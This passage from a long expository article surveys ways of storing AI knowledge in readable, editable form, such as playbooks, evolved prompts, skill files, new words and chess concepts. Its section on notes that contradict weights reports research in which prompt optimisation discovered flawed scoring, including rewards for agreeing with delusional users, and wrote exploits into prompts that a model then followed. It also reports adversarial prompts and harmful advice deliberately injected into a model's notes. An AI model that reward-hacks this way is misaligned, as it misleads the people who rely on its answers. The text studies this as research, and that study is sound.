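| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

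The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights and guessed again when a test went badly. The largest model measured its activations first and used each test to choose its next step. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this conclusion fairly well, although each model had only one session. Conditions were less equal when the models edited their own weights. The largest model withdrew its edit under the 16,384-token limit the others had, but succeeded in sessions with a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

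### Fixing a fault and adding a fact

The repairs to the Qwen models and to the car removed malfunctions. Malfunctions suit this method because they show up in ordinary test scores, which rise once the malfunctions are fixed. The language models already had most of the knowledge needed for the right answers in their weights. Takehi and colleagues write that their edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

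The doctor's complaint about simvastatin is different because the network lacks a particular fact about an enzyme, which the doctor has to supply. The network still finishes its answer, and none of its weights is hundreds of times too large. Neither team asked a language model to write an expert's fact into the weights of a trained network, so these experiments show that a model can repair certain faults, but not that it can add an expert's knowledge. A language model could use ROME as a tool, but the result would have the same weaknesses as any other ROME edit.

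### What the doctor could check

The doctor could read the model's explanation first, but a confident diagnosis is weak evidence that the model is right. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Mahon (2026) found that language models consistently report bugs in correct programs, and damage correct programs more often than they repair faulty ones. That study tested ordinary program code, which models have far more practice with than weights. Even a correct diagnosis may be incomplete. In the damaged copy, the model named the right matrix, but only a separate experiment showed that its other changes did harm.

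The edit is a short program, so an engineer can read it and reverse it exactly. Most doctors could not judge it, and even an engineer would struggle to predict which answers will change from an edit like "add 0.5 to the time-step bias".

The doctor can, however, test the network before and after. Fan and colleagues use a paired test, in which both versions answer the same $m$ questions. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes in score from question to question, the average change has a standard error of

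$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose the doctor writes 100 questions about drug interactions, and the edit corrects 12 answers but makes 4 correct ones wrong. The net gain is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.9, which is only just distinguishable from chance. The doctor would also want to read the 4 new errors, because one of them could be more dangerous than all 12 mistakes that the edit fixed.

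The doctor should keep these questions from the model that makes the edit, as Fan and colleagues did with their reserved problems, so that it cannot tailor the edit to them. The test should also include unrelated questions and use the hospital's own settings, since Astra's edit helped in one mode and slightly hurt in the other. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every edited model before anyone uses it. A doctor could do so only from the test results, as after ordinary retraining, because the proxy does not make the weights any more readable.

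## Written notes and playbooks as the place where learning is stored

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. It attempts a task, writes down what it learned in ordinary text, and reads that text before the next attempt. A doctor could read and correct such a note, even if she could judge an edit to the weights only by testing the model. Some widely used tools already work partly this way. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) point out in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex rely heavily on written memories, skills and user preferences.

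### One cycle of a playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built a system called ACE that keeps its notes in a playbook of short, separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counts of how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful. The same language model plays three roles: Generator, Reflector and Curator. Suppose it has to split a cable bill among roommates using payment and contacts apps (the details here are invented):

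1. The Generator reads the playbook and attempts the task. It divides the bill by the number of roommates, forgets to count the user, and asks each roommate for too much. It also marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, with any error messages and sometimes the correct answer, and works out what went wrong.
3. The Curator writes one new entry: "When splitting a bill, divide by the number of roommates plus one." Ordinary code adds it to the playbook and leaves the other advice as it was. A later step merges entries that mean nearly the same thing.

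ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% without correct answers to learn from, because whether the model's code had run served as feedback.

Feedback of that kind isn't always available. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, ACE scored 78.3% when it learned from correct answers. Without them it scored 71.1%, barely above the model's 70.7% with no playbook. When ACE learned during the test itself, again without correct answers, the score fell to 67.3%. A hospital would face this problem often, since it may take weeks to learn whether advice about a patient was right. In the meantime, a model that misjudges its own advice will write the misjudgement into the playbook.

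### What happens when a model rewrites everything

The small additions matter because language models tend to shorten long texts when they rewrite them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks on AppWorld, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

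That was a single run, but a controlled comparison supports it. On the easier part of AppWorld, the model averaged 53.3% without notes and 70.3% with ACE. When the researchers made ACE rewrite its whole playbook each time, the average fell to 56.9%, erasing most of the gain.

A full rewrite of the notes could delete a doctor's correction along with everything else, and nobody would notice unless they compared the versions. Separate entries are much easier to protect. They are *editable*, because the doctor can correct just the one about simvastatin, and *learned*, because the model wrote them from its own attempts.

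### Prompts that evolve

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, improves a whole prompt by trial and error. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the model on a few training examples.
2. A language model reads the results, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
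3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
4. It tests the surviving prompts on a separate set of examples and adds them to the pool.

GEPA chooses a prompt to revise at random from those that score best on at least one example, favouring prompts that lead on many. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always chose the prompt with the best average, because that prompt often could not be improved further.

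One prompt began as a single line asking the model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA turned it into a page of advice that a librarian could read and disagree with. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which stores what it learns in weights. Across six tasks, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 45.2% with neither method, 48.9% with reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. But reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

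The prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3 also worked in GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the score a little further, to 65.2%. An edit to Qwen3's weights could not be moved to another model in this way.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that GEPA's preference for short prompts loses detail that specialised work needs. Their comparison, with DeepSeek-V3.1, supports this on three of the four kinds of task:

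| Task | No notes | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps | 42.4% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Financial analysis | 69.1% | 72.5% | 81.9% |
| Medical diagnosis | 75.2% | 76.4% | 90.2% |
| Writing database queries | 47.8% | 52.2% | 52.9% |

The ACE paper concedes that some tasks need only a short instruction. ACE's playbook also more than doubled the text the model had to read on AppWorld, although the provider's cache can offset much of the extra cost. But ACE has an advantage for an expert who wants to make corrections, because an entry stays in place, while GEPA may reword or drop a corrected line in its next rewrite.

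Skill files divide such knowledge by task. Each is a document with instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts, which an agent loads when it needs them. People write many of these files, and whoever owns them may own part of an employee's expertise, but models can write them too. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves skills for learning, each of which tells an agent how to study its past attempts and turn them into notes. The paper lists immunity to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities, among the advantages of text over weights. The weights do stay fixed, but the notes can still be lost. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost more than 99% of its notes in one step, so text is safer mainly because anyone can keep a copy.

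### Who played the expert

A model that reflects on its own failures can't supply knowledge it never had. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, therefore ask an expert, but only about the decisions that seem to matter most. An agent attempts each training task eight times, and SynAct looks for points where different attempts reached the same situation and then acted differently. It scores each point by how much the choice of action $A$ reveals about the final outcome $O$:

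$$I(A;O) = H(O) - \sum_a p(a)\,H(O \mid A = a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $p(a)$ is the share of attempts that took action $a$. Suppose four attempts query one database table and all end with the answer 12, while four others query a different table and all end with 15. Before anyone knows the action, the two answers are equally likely, so $H(O) = 1$. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the score is 1 bit. If all eight attempts had ended with 12, the score would be 0 and the expert's time would be more useful elsewhere.

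The score doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If 12 and 15 are both wrong, the score is still 1 bit, whereas a score based on success would be 0 because every attempt failed. The tasks an agent always fails are often the ones where it most needs an expert.

The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions together, groups the failures by cause, and writes a rule of two to four lines with a description of the mistake it prevents. The agent first tries each new task without the rule. If it fails, a language model checks whether the failure fits the description, and if so, the agent reads the rule and tries again. The rule is withheld at first because always having it in context lowered a weak agent's accuracy by as much as 17.6 points.

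SynAct improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of four agent models and four sets of tasks, by 11.7 points on average. The expert in these experiments was Claude Opus, a stronger language model, so the results show that one model can teach another through short written rules, but not how well a doctor would diagnose a batch of failed attempts. The precaution also relies on knowing that the first attempt failed, which a benchmark can check automatically but a doctor with a new patient usually can't.

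*Handling Open-Vocabulary Constructs in Formalizing Specifications* (Hasan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes ROLEX, a system that translates technical requirements into formal logic and needs less input from the expert. When ROLEX encounters an unfamiliar phrase such as "is a regular file", the expert supplies the right formal expression once, and ROLEX looks it up whenever a similar phrase appears. The system needs no retraining, and the resulting dictionary helped on all three kinds of translation the researchers tried. Here too, the researchers simulated the expert's corrections instead of collecting them from a person.

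In a March 2026 study, *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems*, Wolter, Haag and colleagues recruited five specialists in visualisation literacy, the study of how people read charts. Their system, Seedentia, drafted research questions from academic papers, and the specialists edited the drafts. Seedentia then inferred general advice from the edits and added it to the context for later drafts, including drafts for other people. For example, if specialists kept adding how experienced a chart's readers were, Seedentia could infer that research questions should specify the target users' expertise.

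This method is appealing because experts teach the model while doing their ordinary work, and may pass on knowledge they would not have thought to state. Seedentia extracted 46 pieces of knowledge. Wolter and colleagues acknowledge that five people are too few to show whether the drafts systematically improved. Experts' edits also don't include the reasons for them, so the inferred advice may be wrong or too broad. RAID therefore requires the expert's approval of each inferred definition before it spreads.

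### A format for one piece of knowledge

"Specify the expertise of the target users" is useful advice for some research questions and irrelevant to others, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. Gao and colleagues propose a fuller record. They want an explicit knowledge layer that exists apart from any one model, so that many agents can contribute to it and later models can inherit it. Each unit in the layer has five parts:

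$$\kappa = (c, f, C, \pi, \rho)$$

The doctor's correction about simvastatin could fill in one unit like this (the history is invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content, $c$ | Do not combine clarithromycin with simvastatin. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin, and the build-up can destroy muscle. |
| Form, $f$ | Plain text |
| Conditions, $C$ | Also applies to other drugs that strongly block this enzyme. Exception: the patient stops taking simvastatin during the antibiotic course. |
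| Provenance, $\pi$ | The model drafted version 1 from 40 medication reviews. A hospital doctor corrected it on 2 December 2026, citing the simvastatin product label. |
| Status, $\rho$ | Version 2, confirmed by a pharmacist. Version 1 called the combination safe and was wrong from the start. |

The last two rows give the date, source and reason that the edit request in the Northfield example lacked. An ACE entry has advice and a rough record of how useful that advice has been, but no separate place for conditions or sources.

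Conditions should also record whether advice depends on a particular model. A note such as "work through long medication lists in batches of ten" may reflect a weakness of the model that wrote it, and a stronger successor would do better to ignore it. Gao and colleagues warn that the format doesn't guarantee accuracy. If software merges two units and drops the exception about stopping simvastatin, the new unit will look complete but be wrong.

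### When a note contradicts the weights

Even when a note is complete, the model's weights may still make a different answer more likely. The text store that Jung, Lee and Lim tested nearly always gave the new answer, but it also suppressed the old one, so the result doesn't show how often a note alone would override the weights.

In November 2026, Biddulph and Carroll reported experiments closer to the deletion test for the *used* condition. They ran GEPA on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, half of the MMLU questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded that answer. In another, the scoring rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. GEPA tended to find these flaws and add instructions for exploiting them to the prompt. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights then followed the instructions, a behaviour called reward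 hacking. The hacking decreased after a second language model deleted the offending lines, so the behaviour depended on them, and the answers improved by the standard the researchers cared about.

The researchers also trained the same model on these tasks by reinforcement learning. When that model exploited a flaw, the trick appeared less consistently in its chain of thought than in GEPA's prompts, and there was no line to delete. The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because most GEPA runs included explicit requests for such tricks, and the researchers chose tricks a model can carry out without reasoning in words. The model that made the deletions also had a specific trick to look for, whereas a doctor reading an unfamiliar playbook would not.

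Bad notes can also override good knowledge. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instructed the Reflector to give harmful advice on the financial labelling task. When it did this at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the 70.7% the model reached with no playbook. When it did this at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, only slightly below the usual 78.3%. The model's weights or the useful playbook entries evidently limited the damage, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

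A note may affect answers in ways that its meaning doesn't suggest. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that made a model worse. One such prompt kept the original instructions but added trivia, such as that honey never spoils. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder "&lt;final answer&gt;" instead of filling it in. Nobody would predict that effect from reading the sentence about honey, so plain language doesn't always meet the *readable* condition.

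These experiments show that models act on notes, including notes that lower their accuracy. None of them measures how often a single note overrides a single fact already stored in the model's weights. The doctor can check a particular case by running the deletion test with several wordings of the question. If the model calls the combination unsafe only when the note about simvastatin is present, the note has overridden the weights.

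### Text as the source code for weights

Small models follow written instructions less reliably, and long instructions make every use slower and more expensive. Program-as-Weights (PAW) lets people edit the instructions as text, then converts the text into weights before the model runs. Similarly, a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a file that the computer executes.

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which a developer writes a description such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." One model rewrites it clearly and adds a few examples. A second model reads the original and the rewrite and produces an adapter, a set of about 38.5 million extra weights that fits in a 23-megabyte file. A small general model with 0.6 billion weights loads the adapter and also reads the rewritten description before each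 email. Compiling the description takes about two seconds.

On test descriptions that the system had not seen in training, the results were as follows:

| Model | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Small model with the description alone | 9.8% |
| Small model with PAW | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 with 32 billion weights and the description alone | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with the description alone | 96.1% |

GPT-5.2 had an advantage because it also wrote the test questions and their answers. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, PAW scored 50.7% and the larger Qwen3 model 51.9%, so the small model roughly matched one about 50 times its size. The first row also bears on whether models use notes, since the small model had the same instructions as GPT-5.2 but could rarely carry them out.

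A slower method does better on hard cases. In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) use large language models to write examples from the description, then train the adapter on them for about a minute. On a set of tasks where none of the fast compiler's answers were exactly right, 83.6% of the slower method's answers had the right meaning. Deng and colleagues advise checking the adapter's outputs where correctness must be guaranteed, because it may inherit errors from the models that wrote the examples.

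An expert can correct a PAW function by editing its description and compiling it again, and can restore the old file if the result is worse. Each function has its own adapter, so the edit doesn't affect other functions. But PAW's compiler, unlike an ordinary one, isn't guaranteed to preserve the meaning of its source. Even if the description of the email classifier is perfect, the adapter may misclassify some emails, and reading the description won't reveal which ones. Gao and colleagues therefore exclude generated adapters from explicit knowledge, even when they come from readable documents. The description itself counts as learned only if a model wrote it from data.

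### Searching for a text that people would believe

GEPA keeps whatever text earns a high score, which is why it kept tricks as well as good advice. Paul Christiano proposed a search, called "learning the prior", that would also take account of what people find plausible. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the idea using photographs of dogs. Every husky in the training photographs $D$ stands on snow, but some that the system must recognise later stand on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". The sugar beet network that classified leaves by the gel beneath them made the same kind of mistake.

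Imitative generalisation looks for a set of written instructions, $z$, that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term is the prior, which is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. The second is the likelihood, which measures how well people label the training photographs $x$ with their correct breeds $y$ when following the instructions. Because people do the labelling, instructions that only a machine could use would score badly.

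Suppose that "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any dog above white pixels" both lead people to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 photographs. The likelihood term is then −10.5 for both. If people give the first instruction a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 100,000, the totals are −15.1 and −22.0, and the sensible instruction wins. (These numbers are invented.)

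However, a large dataset that consistently favours a false clue can outweigh people's prior judgement that the clue is absurd. If the snow rule fitted slightly better, with a probability of 0.91 per photograph, it would overtake the sensible rule after about 625 photographs.

People could not rate millions of candidate texts, so the scheme trains models to imitate their ratings and labels. Once the search has found the best text, people use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from those labels to label the rest. The models only have to imitate people on the kind of example they trained on, because people use the text to handle the change from snow to grass. Barnes describes the scheme as a research proposal with serious open questions.

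One of those questions is how long $z$ would have to be. To compete with an ordinary network, it would have to contain everything useful that the network could learn from the same data. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up as much space as about 2.7 billion words of English, which would take 20 years to read without a break. Networks probably hold less knowledge than their file size suggests, but even a hundredth of that text would take more than two months to read.

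Barnes hopes that AI assistants could find the relevant passages, or that two models could debate an answer and cite passages in support. The person would then judge a few paragraphs at a time. But no one would have read the whole text, so its reliability would depend on the assistants bringing up the passages that matter.

Another option is to let $z$ be a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". The text would be shorter because the network would handle the details that are tedious to describe. The labels would have to be accurate, but a good fit to the data wouldn't guarantee that, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the training photographs perfectly. Barnes suggests that the prior could help rule this out, since people would find it implausible for a husky detector to ignore ears, tail and coat.

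Searching for $z$ is also hard, because text has no gradients to guide the search. GEPA has since shown that a language model can search for useful prompts about a page long. Barnes considers the biggest problem to be that some knowledge is hard to put into words. It is easier to teach someone to recognise a dog breed with photographs than with a description, and for subjects such as protein folding, it is unclear what instructions a person could follow.

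## Knowledge that experts or models cannot put into words

If some knowledge can't be put into words, as Barnes fears, no written store can hold everything that experts and models know. The strongest argument against a shared store builds on this:

1. Much expert skill is tacit, so experts can't state it.
2. Models learn patterns for which people have no words.
3. A readable form leaves out both.
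4. A readable store must therefore be less capable than an ordinary model, or incomplete.

### What experts leave unsaid

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how. Polanyi thought this happens because skilled people rely on many details while attending to something else. Pianists who start to watch their own fingers may have to stop playing.

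This helps explain why experts' descriptions have gaps, but experts may be able to fill some of those gaps when asked the right questions. In 2012, Richard Clark and colleagues compared ways of getting trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the main artery of the leg. Structured interviews about each step and decision produced descriptions about 70% more complete and accurate than the surgeons' unaided recall.

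Other people can sometimes put into words what most experts can't. Professionals who sort day-old chicks by sex take years to learn the skill, and many can't explain it. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified a small structure whose shape usually differs between males and females. Novices sorted photographs with about 60% accuracy before reading about this difference and 84% afterwards, similar to experienced sorters on the same pictures. The professionals remain much faster with live chicks, and novices can't learn that speed from a page of text.

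Some skills are difficult to put into words, such as a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on tissue. But knowledge can be readable without being in words. The physician who redrew the temperature curve for sepsis could show what shape they thought it should have without describing it.

Models can also learn tacit skills from examples, as they did with face recognition. This avoids the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because no one has to state the skill, but it puts the skill into weights that the expert can't read. Tacit skill is therefore less of an obstacle to teaching a model than to checking what it has learned.

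### Chess concepts that nobody had named

Chess is a good place to test whether models learn patterns that people have no words for, because programs play far better than people and playing strength is easy to measure. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search compares the likely continuations.

People already have names for much of what AlphaZero learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the network was never trained on human games. The overlap may shrink as models improve. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another chess model became less human-like as it became more capable. Its detector for "knight outposts", which are squares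 where a knight is hard to drive away, was 83.6% accurate on ordinary games but 72.4% accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without names. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separated them:

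$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t, j$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ denotes the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ denotes the activations at the same point in a worse continuation that branches off at move $j$. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps most entries at zero. Because $v = 0$ also satisfies the inequality, a further rule has to exclude it. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

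An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), checked the method on ideas that already had labels. On unseen examples, the inequality held 92% of the time for strategic themes and 76% of the time for ideas from the chess engine Stockfish.

The researchers then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept only the concepts that it could learn and apply to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained, but this is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people could learn, because many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only one position.

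Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of these concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
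|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

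The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are harder to influence in this way. They call the result a proof of concept.

One AlphaZero concept is hard to put into words, although people can describe the plan in each puzzle that illustrates it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. In another, it makes a quiet queen move, which a grandmaster explained in a few sentences. The researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles had in common, but the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

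This supports the premise that models learn patterns without names, but it weakens the inference that patterns without words are unreadable. The *readable* condition requires only correct predictions, which is what the puzzles measured. The puzzles aren't a shared store, though, because AlphaZero never uses them and would play the same way if someone changed them.

Go players may also have learned from machines without being given explanations. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly unsettled areas of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals allow more of this dependence than their predecessors, which brings their play closer to that of Go programs. The increase was sharpest after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, but it began around 2008,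 so AlphaGo can't fully explain it. The games also can't show what the players understood.

### How far short descriptions go

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested how well short, named ideas account for a chess engine's preferences. Language models wrote each idea, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", as a Python function that returns true or false for any position.

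A good idea should be true of positions that follow the engine's best move, and false both of positions that follow a weaker move and of similar-looking positions where a later mistake has lost the advantage. An idea's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups, so an idea that is always true scores zero.

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average when it was only asked for ideas. It scored 29.6%, the best result of any model, when it first built a collection of ideas and tested them on 200,000 positions. Choosing the best idea for each position, with hindsight, from those that eight models had selected would have scored 66.0%. The models therefore had better ideas available than the ones they usually relied on, so the low scores don't prove that the knowledge can't be put into words.

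The test measures whether ideas separate good positions from bad ones, but not whether the engine uses those ideas. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations built from tested ideas 59.9% of the time, but the margin of error includes 50%, which would mean no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, even though they shared a vocabulary.

### New words for machine concepts

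If a concept has no name, people could invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. An engineer adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and uses pairs of better and worse answers to train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model doesn't change, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

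In one experiment, the word stood for the Gemma model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma had learned the word, but the experiment did not test whether a person could learn its meaning.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma to explain such words. They then put the explanation in the prompt instead of the word, to see whether it had the same effect. On their scale, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples. Across seven simple properties, such as brevity and flattery, the new words averaged 92%. Long explanations, which another model condensed from Gemma's answers, averaged 83%, and the best single synonyms averaged 39%.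 Explanations sometimes failed to capture what a word did. One word that made Gemma overuse "like" scored 103%, while its explanation scored 32%.

Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened a Gemini model's answers. A person who read "lack" in a knowledge store would not have predicted this effect, so models could use the entry without people being able to understand it.

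Ordinary words work well for concepts that already have names. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on a Mistral model. For short answers, the instruction scored 94.8% and the new word 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction scored 85.7% and the new word 69.2%.

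A fairer test needs a concept that is hard to describe. One experiment by Hewitt and colleagues came close, using a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. With this word, 66.7% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28.1% with five examples instead. The word lets people control the property, but nobody has shown that it helps them recognise the property themselves.

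Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They want new words because short names are easier to use and combine. If they are right, the problem is often that people lack short words for what a model knows, and how hard a readable store is to use depends on how long its descriptions have to be.

### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

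Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt, reports that Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science". Krenn considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Krenn proposes building tools, possibly with AI, that break such solutions into manageable pieces.

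This should help when a solution is merely long. It may help less when the method is unfamiliar, since a physicist could check each of a thousand steps and still not see why they work together. The pieces could still be useful for a shared store, because the physicist can replace a faulty one if the computer runs the same pieces that the physicist reads. Newsroom America also notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would want to explain their methods to colleagues.

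Philosophers disagree about whether people need to understand a model in order to learn from it. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the sceptical view that a model can help people understand its subject only if they can understand the model. Emily Sullivan challenged this in 2022, arguing that the evidence connecting a model to its subject matters more than the model's opacity. If Sullivan is right, physicists could learn about a material from an opaque model that experiments support. However, they would still need something like a shared store to correct what the model had learned.

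### Stores with gaps and stores that take study

An incomplete store makes the model less capable only if the model has to rely on the store alone. If the model also keeps its weights, it can still use whatever the store leaves out, but experts cannot read or correct that part.

An incomplete store should at least show where its gaps are. Steerling-8B does this to a limited extent by showing how much each unknown concept contributes to an answer. A hospital's system could warn the doctor when an answer about simvastatin depends heavily on unnamed parts. The doctor would then know to check the answer elsewhere, but would need another way to correct the parts that produced it.

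A store could also contain entries that experts can read only after study. Doctors already accept this for X-rays, which take years of training to interpret. For a concept without a name, the entry could be a set of examples, like the grandmasters' puzzles. Learning every concept this way would be impractical, since an hour on each of Steerling-8B's 101,196 unknown concepts would take about 50 working years. Experts would have to concentrate on the concepts behind important decisions.

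Examples are also harder to edit than sentences. An expert could replace some examples, but retraining the model on the new set would again be indirect feedback.

### How to measure the loss

The most direct test is to make a model rely on the store alone and compare it with the best unrestricted model on new cases. A useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that the store achieves:

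$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score with store} - \text{score without it}}{\text{best unrestricted score} - \text{score without it}}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested rulebooks that came from less data than the unrestricted models had. For these rulebooks, the share is 44% on contracts, 59% on hospital readmissions and 17% on paper acceptance. On the pneumonia records, however, the readable curves predicted at least as well as opaque methods. The loss depends on the task, so a good result in one field is weak evidence of a good result in another.

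An average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. A store that matched the best model on 98% of prescriptions would still be dangerous if the other 2% included most of the serious drug interactions. Researchers should report such cases separately, and repeat the comparison as models improve, in case the gap between the store and the best model grows.

Researchers need to test separately whether people understand the store. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests asking people to predict whether a machine concept applies to new examples. If nobody can check the answers, researchers can measure whether people get better at a task, such as winning chess games. As with wrong entries in a store, the most informative examples are those where the model departs from accepted practice.

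Such a test needs a comparison group and more people than the AlphaZero study had. The grandmasters' scores in that study rose from 25% to 47%. If half of that gain came from learning to look for strange moves, a comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles would reach about 36%. To distinguish that difference from chance, each group would have to attempt at least 160 new puzzles, or about 12 puzzles for each of 13 players.

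## What an auditor can learn from readable knowledge

An auditor judges a model that someone else built, often on behalf of people who can't examine it themselves, such as loan applicants. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, warns that when an obscure algorithm decides who gets credit, consumers can't tell why it made a decision or whether the decision was fair.

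Suppose the law forbids a lender to consider applicants' ethnic origin, and a regulator asks an auditor whether the lender's model does so anyway. The application form has no question about origin, but other details may indicate it, such as a name or regular payments to relatives abroad. A name has no bearing on whether someone can repay. Payments abroad leave less money for repayments, but equal payments to relatives in the same country reduce it by the same amount, so the model should treat the two alike. The auditor can therefore test whether the score changes when only the name, or only the destination of the payments, changes.

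### The same question for three models

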